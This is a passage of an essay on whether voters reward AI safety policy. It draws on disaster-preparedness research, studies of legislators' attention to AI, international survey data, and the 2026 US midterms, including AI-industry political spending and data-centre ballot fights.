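which is false for any stake. A campaign that makes voters care ten times as much about AI safety does nothing to help them tell a careful government from a careless one.

The result is almost as bad if policy makes only a small difference. Suppose a catastrophe has a 0.1% chance of happening during a good leader's term and a 0.3% chance during a bad leader's. After a quiet term, the probability that the incumbent is good rises from 0.55 to 0.5505. The gain from learning is 0.0004, so if the effort of checking counts as 1, the stake would have to exceed 2,500, instead of 12.5, to justify it. A voter with a smaller stake would be right not to check, even though a bad leader triples the danger. Voters also could not learn from the catastrophe itself if it caused human extinction.

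Smaller accidents can fill some of this gap, but only if policy affects how often they happen. Voters can learn something about a government's competence from the Hugging Face attack if better rules would have made it less likely. If the attack was equally likely under any government, it raises attention without helping anyone vote better. Voters may not draw that distinction. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels found that voters punish incumbents for droughts and floods, which no president controls.

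When voters pay attention to an issue but can't see the work of prevention, their attention may also distort politicians' priorities. Politicians gain most from preventing failures that voters would notice before the next election, such as a chatbot scandal, and least from reducing a danger that may take 20 years to appear.

### Relief and preparedness

The best evidence on whether voters reward prevention comes from natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared federal disaster spending in American counties with votes there for the president's party in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood control. They controlled for each county's lasting characteristics, its previous vote for the party and national conditions in each election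 year, to avoid mistaking a county's politics for the effect of the spending.

Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief spending in a county from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, or about one extra vote per $27,000. Spending on disaster preparedness had no detectable effect. The estimates imply that the same increase in preparedness spending would change the vote share by between −0.6 and +0.1 points, so a lack of data doesn't fully explain the null result.

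Yet preparedness spending saved far more than it cost. A 1% increase, about $6.7 million, reduced damage over the next election cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. Including later years, Healy and Malhotra estimated that each dollar was worth about $15. The government nevertheless spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. They estimated that spending another $1 per person on preparedness, or $291 million in total, would have left Americans about $4 billion better off, although they noted that the best projects probably get funded first.

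Healy and Malhotra tested several explanations for why voters do not reward preparedness spending. Voters did not reward projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved the credit is unlikely to be the main reason. They also did not reward large projects more than small ones. Voters rewarded relief paid to individuals but not relief that went to communities, such as debris removal, and only 0.4% of preparedness spending went to individuals. The result may therefore reflect a preference for direct payments more than a preference for relief over prevention.

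The comparison is also observational. Counties received 1.8% more relief for each extra percentage point of the vote they had previously given the president's party. Healy and Malhotra adjusted for this, but presidents may have directed relief to places where they had other reasons to expect gains.

Surveys give a very different picture of what voters want. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) found strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it. The researchers surveyed 3,000 Americans in 2021 and ran a follow-up in 2023, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026). When respondents were asked to choose, 69% preferred prevention and 20% preferred relief. A majority wanted more spending on prevention even if it meant sacrifices such as higher taxes.

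Both findings can be true, because survey respondents learn from the question itself that prevention is on offer. At a presidential election, voters would have to find out for themselves that flood defences had improved, then give the president credit for a flood that did not happen. *Prevention or relief?* similarly argues that voters may reward relief because they are more aware of it than of prevention.

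Referendums let people vote directly on prevention, and Gilens and colleagues, who examined referendums on disaster policy, concluded that people do vote for it. Healy and Malhotra describe one in California in 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, when 64% of voters approved $4.1 billion in borrowing for flood control. Most of the money was for the Central Valley, yet 67% of voters in distant Los Angeles County supported it.

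Politicians may also underestimate how much voters care about disaster preparation. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. In an accountability model, this belief is enough to make incumbents neglect preparation, because they act on the judgement they expect from voters. A legislator who wrongly expects no reward for preparation will not try it, and so will not find out that voters would have rewarded it.

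Disasters can draw people's attention to prevention for a time. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as the top concern. The fall is probably smaller than it looks, because the later figure counts only first choices, but that is unlikely to explain all of it.

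### Making prevention visible

In the late 1990s the federal disaster agency, FEMA, tried to make preparedness visible through a programme called Project Impact. It gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million and involved local businesses and leaders. Between 1996 and 2000 the Democrats, who held the presidency, did 1.9 points better in the counties that took part than in others. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the counties may have differed in other ways. The next administration cancelled the programme on the day of an earthquake near Seattle, where the programme was credited with limiting the damage.

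For AI, the equivalent would be a public sign of good policy that appears before any disaster, such as the result of an independent audit of how well a government checks AI companies. In the worked example, an audit that good governments pass 80% of the time and bad ones 40% of the time would restore the full gain of 0.08. An easier audit, which 95% of good governments and 85% of bad ones pass, would give a gain of only 0.02. If the effort of looking up the result is set at 1, the stake would then have to exceed 50 for anyone to have reason to look it up.

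## How political leaders respond when AI safety becomes a public issue

In accountability models, leaders act on AI safety if they expect voters to judge them on it. Real leaders may also act because an expert persuaded them, a donor wants it, or they hope to win voters over to their own view. Two studies by the political scientist Daniel Schiff, one of them with Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, provide evidence on these possibilities, using data from before ChatGPT. The 2026 American elections are a larger test, but their results are harder to interpret because voters were also judging many other things.

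### Emails to state legislators

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 American state legislative offices. Each office received one of six emails at random. Each email contained a story, expert information or a description of the think tank (the control), and framed AI as either a technological competition or an ethical problem.

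According to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), the stories covered subjects such as the rivalry between the United States and China, and Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link to further material, or registered for or attended a webinar on AI for legislators.

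Compared with the control email, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 50 in every 1,000 offices sent the control email had responded, a 34% increase would mean only 17 more per 1,000. The ethical framing worked as well as the economic one in both parties.

Legislatures with more staff and money responded more, as did offices in states with less experience of AI policy. Schiff and Schiff point out that the legislatures with the fewest resources probably need the information most, which poses a difficulty for campaigners.

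The experiment measured attention through clicks, which take only a second and may have come from staff. It does not show whether any legislator wrote a bill or changed a vote. The emails did not change what voters cared about, so the results suggest that advocates could get some attention from legislators without making AI a public issue first, at least in 2021, when legislators probably received far fewer messages about AI than they do now.

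### Whether Congress followed the public

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, asked whether members of Congress talk about AI more when the public does. He collected 4.9 million public tweets with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 tweets about AI from members of Congress, then compared the weekly counts.

When public tweeting about AI rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress sent about 1.5 more tweets about AI in the same week, or 22% more than their weekly average. When tweeting by Congress rose by a similar amount, the public tweeted only 2% more. If one group was influencing the other, the public was probably influencing Congress.

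The pattern was less clear for particular subjects. More public tweeting about AI and innovation was associated with 20% more tweeting from Congress on that subject. The figure for ethics was 13%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Schiff concluded that the public has no special role in drawing Congress's attention to the ethics of AI, but the difference between 20% and 13% could easily be due to chance.

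The trend over the three years is a better reason to doubt that the public influenced Congress's attention to ethics. The share of Congress's AI tweets that concerned ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. News coverage, experts or other politicians may have drawn Congress to the subject instead.

People who tweet with the hashtag #AI are also unrepresentative of the general public, and probably include many who work in technology. A big news story could have prompted both groups to tweet in the same week, and Schiff warns against reading the results as cause and effect. He also cites an earlier study of 100 policy topics, which found that the general public does not lead Congress's priorities.

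Legislators now give AI much more attention than they once did. State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, according to Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's *How New Issues Become Polarized*. In Grossmann's podcast *Making AI policy*, the researcher Heonuk Ha describes a boom in AI bills in Congress, on subjects from innovation and security to data governance and health care. Both sources cover AI bills in general, so they are poor evidence of how much attention legislators give to AI safety.

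### Similar publics and different policies

If leaders simply did what the public preferred, countries whose citizens wanted similar things would have similar policies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a survey that provides a way to check this, conducted in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, put governments or companies in charge, and set national or international rules.

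People chose proposals that put safety first about 56% of the time, compared with 44% for those that put innovation first. Safety-first proposals were chosen more often in every country, though in China the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The preference was strongest in the UK, Germany and the US.

Policies differ much more than these preferences do. Lundgren and Tallberg judge the European Union's approach, which stresses precaution and public authority, closest to what citizens want. They judge the American approach, which stresses innovation and leaves more to the market, furthest away, even from what Americans want.

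One possible explanation is that AI safety has low salience, so politicians have little to fear from neglecting it. Another is that leaders have more in common with the people the study classed as elites, who had high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs. These elites also preferred safety, but less strongly than other people did. The survey results do not distinguish between these explanations, and a 12-point gap between hypothetical proposals is a weak mandate for any government.

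### The Bores primary and the money

American politicians had a more concrete reason to think about AI in 2026, because two rival networks of political committees were spending heavily on congressional elections. Leading the Future wants light federal regulation, and Public First wants stricter rules. Both have backers in the AI industry. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

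| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other advocates of AI safety |
| Spending in the 2026 elections | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores | $8 million against | $15 million in favour |

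Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his Democratic primary in June. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) used federal records to calculate that the networks had spent $21.3 million on him, or 42% of their primary spending. The spending against him was partly a warning to others. Sledge describes the strategy, which the crypto industry used in 2024, as building a huge fund to punish candidates who support unwelcome rules and reward potential allies. If it works, legislators who never face such a campaign will still avoid writing AI bills.

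Public First spent almost twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, so it is hard to attribute his defeat to money, though other groups may have spent money too. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026), by contrast, describes him as buried by the technology industry's money.

The warning also hurt those who gave it. NDTV Profit reports that the defeat mobilised advocates of AI safety. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after many OpenAI employees objected. In October Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the group had named, said he would not give again.

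The networks then became much less active. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Observers told him that the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. Another explanation is that Leading the Future thought money did more in primaries, where candidates are less well known and their views on AI are easier to shape, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, a summary of a TechCrunch report.

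AI committees placed their largest general election bet late, on South Carolina's Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). She lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points.

Leading the Future backed 41 winners, but many were in safe seats, so their victories are weak evidence of its power. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that candidates backed by crypto and AI committees lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the election. But much of the committees' money came from crypto, and a national swing against the Republicans would have hurt many of these candidates anyway.

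Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida. He nevertheless ended up supporting state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed, according to NDTV Profit.

### Laws, promises and permits

Some leaders acted before voters gave AI much weight. Scott Wiener in California and Manny Rutinel in Colorado, like Bores in New York, had already written major state AI laws when they ran for Congress in 2026. Both won, with help from Public First. Their laws came before that summer's AI incidents, so they cannot have been a response to them. The legislators may have been trying to lead public opinion, or may simply have thought the laws were right.

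The federal government did much less, although AI was constantly in the news by September. At the end of that month, President Trump announced that six leading AI developers had agreed to safety principles, including working with independent auditors. The accord is voluntary, and Reuters reported that it names no consequences for companies that ignore it. Congress had passed no law limiting AI. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 57% of voters, including a third of Republicans, said the administration was not taking the risks seriously enough, and 54% said the same of Congress.

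The accord could be a response to public worry, since it came after weeks of alarming headlines, or equally to the companies, some of whose leaders had just called for a slower pace. Either way, it let Trump show he was doing something without imposing a rule. He usually defends his refusal to set limits by saying that the US would fall behind China. He also cannot run again, so he has less to fear from voters than leaders in the models do, although his party still had to face an election in November.

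On data centres, by contrast, politicians changed position. In 2025 the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, said the state would be the "epicenter of AI development". In 2026 he announced that it would stop issuing new permits for data centres, as Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The advocacy group Public Citizen then found that Texas was still issuing some, and the state had to shut down its automatic permit system. Texas's attorney general, Ken Paxton, also changed his view. In Pennsylvania the Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

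These shifts are the clearest signs that leaders were following the public. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, interpreted Abbott's and Shapiro's shifts that way, though he admitted he had not seen their private polls. Shapiro won after changing his position, but Abbott and Paxton lost after changing theirs. Voters may not have believed politicians who changed position late, or they may have been voting mainly on something else.

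### What voters said and how they voted

Before the midterms, Quinnipiac asked voters whether they would be more likely to back a candidate who supports stricter guardrails on AI or one who wants to move faster. WSHU reported that nearly three-quarters chose guardrails, and quoted the pollster's analyst as saying 7 in 10. The candidates in the question differed only on AI, but real candidates also differ in party, record and views on prices, so the result measures preferences about AI policy more than it predicts votes.

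Polls taken at or after the election asked what had mattered. The answers depended heavily on the question.

| Poll | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, before the election | Which candidate voters would be more likely to support | About 7 in 10 preferred the one who wanted guardrails |
| NBC exit poll | How much data centres mattered to their vote for Congress | 23% "crucial", another 33% a "major" factor |
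| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI, last on the list |

Brent Buchanan, founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, gave the 1% figure at an event described in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). The result does not contradict NBC's, because NBC asked about data centres rather than AI and did not ask respondents to weigh them against other issues.

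If 1% of voters chose a candidate because of AI, and they split 7 to 3 in favour of guardrails, the margin would shift 0.4 percentage points towards the candidate who wanted guardrails, compared with an even split. That would matter only in a very close race, but politicians do not know in advance which races will be that close, so even a small group of such voters may make them careful.

The difference between preferences and votes is clearest among Republicans. According to CBS News, most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats, but Democrats were more likely to oppose data centres to begin with, so the issue may not have changed any votes.

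In TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), survey researchers report that 65% of the 1,000 American adults they surveyed in August opposed data centres in their communities. Of these opponents, 48% planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25% for the Republican. Opposition still predicted support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic traits.

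This remains a correlation. Many Democrats campaigned against data centres, so people who had already decided to vote for them may have adopted the party's view. Discontent with Trump and the economy is also a simpler explanation for the Democrats' victory. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and found that voters who thought the economy was bad chose Democrats. Trump's approval rating was 38% in early exit polls. A better test would compare the swing in districts where the Democrat campaigned on data centres with the swing in similar districts where the Democrat did not.

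When voters could decide on data centres alone, their votes matched their stated preferences. Mills reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas.

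These contests were not a random sample of American towns. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The institute is a libertarian think tank that opposes a national ban, but this is a fair reason not to count each measure as a separate judgment on AI.

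The ballot measures also do not show that people voted for AI safety. In the August survey, opponents of data centres gave their reasons in their own words, and 28% of answers mentioned concern for the environment, while 13% mentioned distrust of AI or the AI industry. By election day, two-thirds of voters told NBC that AI would do society more harm than good. But a politician who wanted to satisfy them could block a data centre without changing how AI models are tested.

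### Whether advocates should want salience

Advocates of AI safety disagree about whether to make AI an election issue. Those in favour argue that leaders will not regulate a rich industry until they fear voters more than its money. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of being on the wrong side of voters than of pro-AI spending.

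The case for raising public attention to AI safety is strongest where opponents of regulation only have to block it. A federal law has to pass the House and the Senate and avoid a veto, and a spokesman for Leading the Future noted after the election that AI regulation would need 60 votes in the Senate. If nobody is paying attention, the side that prefers no law wins by default. Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI reduces mobilisation, which would give parties another reason to stay silent. In 2026, during a visible public backlash, governors of both parties changed their positions and the industry's biggest political network retreated, while years of expert warnings had not achieved either.

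In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that once part of AI policy gets a lot of public attention, it starts to depend on the general political mood instead of the policy's merits. If people are worried about AI and jobs, for example, they will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. Politicians then attach AI to whatever they were already campaigning on, because that is easier than learning about a new danger or building a new coalition.

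Leicht's main example is the interest that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have taken in AI safety. Some advocates consider this a success. Leicht thinks the Democratic left would have turned against AI anyway, because doing so fits its campaign against corporate power, and that the bill Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez produced is too badly designed to work or pass. He expects the bill's success to depend more on what Americans think of democratic socialism than on anything about AI.

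The midterms provide some support for this. Data centres gave climate groups a new argument. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026) reports that one group, Climate Power, promoted a poll in which Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters. Its president said the issue had defined affordability. According to the Cato Institute, Sanders used the local votes to call for a national ban. Mamo, who works to help Democrats win, said at the event Mills covered that he did not think a nationwide ban on building data centres was a good idea.

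Jacobson and colleagues offer more systematic evidence from a survey of 129 state legislative offices and a study of debates over AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Early on, the two parties often cooperated, partly because neither had a settled position on AI and both listened to academics. Cooperation became harder as AI was tied to issues that already divided the parties. This resembles what Leicht fears, but public attention may not be the cause. The debates took place between 2019 and 2022, when few voters cared about AI, and the researchers also blame better organised lobbying and proposals for tougher rules, neither of which would be prevented by keeping AI out of the news.

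Leicht wants to avoid salience mainly where he thinks a law has to be precise, as with the safety of the most advanced AI systems and international treaties. He accepts that large-scale redistribution to people who lose their jobs to AI could not happen without salience. He also thinks it is effective for blocking proposals. When Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, a coalition that ranged from Nashville musicians to people worried about extinction helped defeat it, although its members agreed on little else.

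The disagreement therefore depends partly on how much harm a badly designed law would do. Suppose a quiet approach has a 10% chance of producing a good law worth 10 units, for an expected value of 1. A public campaign has a 40% chance of producing some law, which is equally likely to be good or bad. If a bad law does 5 units of harm, the campaign is worth

0.4 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) = 1,

the same as the quiet approach. If a bad law does only 2 units of harm, the campaign is worth 1.6 and is the better choice. If it does 8, the campaign is worth only 0.4. Someone who thinks that catastrophe is likely without a law may also accept a worse gamble, as Leicht acknowledges.

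The quiet approach also needs companies that are willing to compromise. Leicht's critics reply that the industry will spend whatever it takes to avoid regulation, and the $8 million campaign against Bores is good evidence for that claim. Leicht calls the critics' reaction rational. He warns companies that if they refuse to compromise now, advocates will turn to populists and the industry will face worse rules later. He advises advocates to prepare good policies that politicians can adopt when the public becomes angry, since advocates cannot prevent that anger. Wiener and Rutinel may be able to do this from inside Congress, because they have already written AI laws and now have colleagues who campaigned against the technology industry.

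Leicht says he is troubled by the democratic objection to keeping an important issue out of public debate. He answers that elected representatives should have some time to work on the problem, at least until the next presidential election, after which voters can judge what they did. That defence is weaker if they do nothing with the time. A month before the midterms, the federal record consisted mainly of a voluntary accord, and voters who were not paying attention had no way to demand more.
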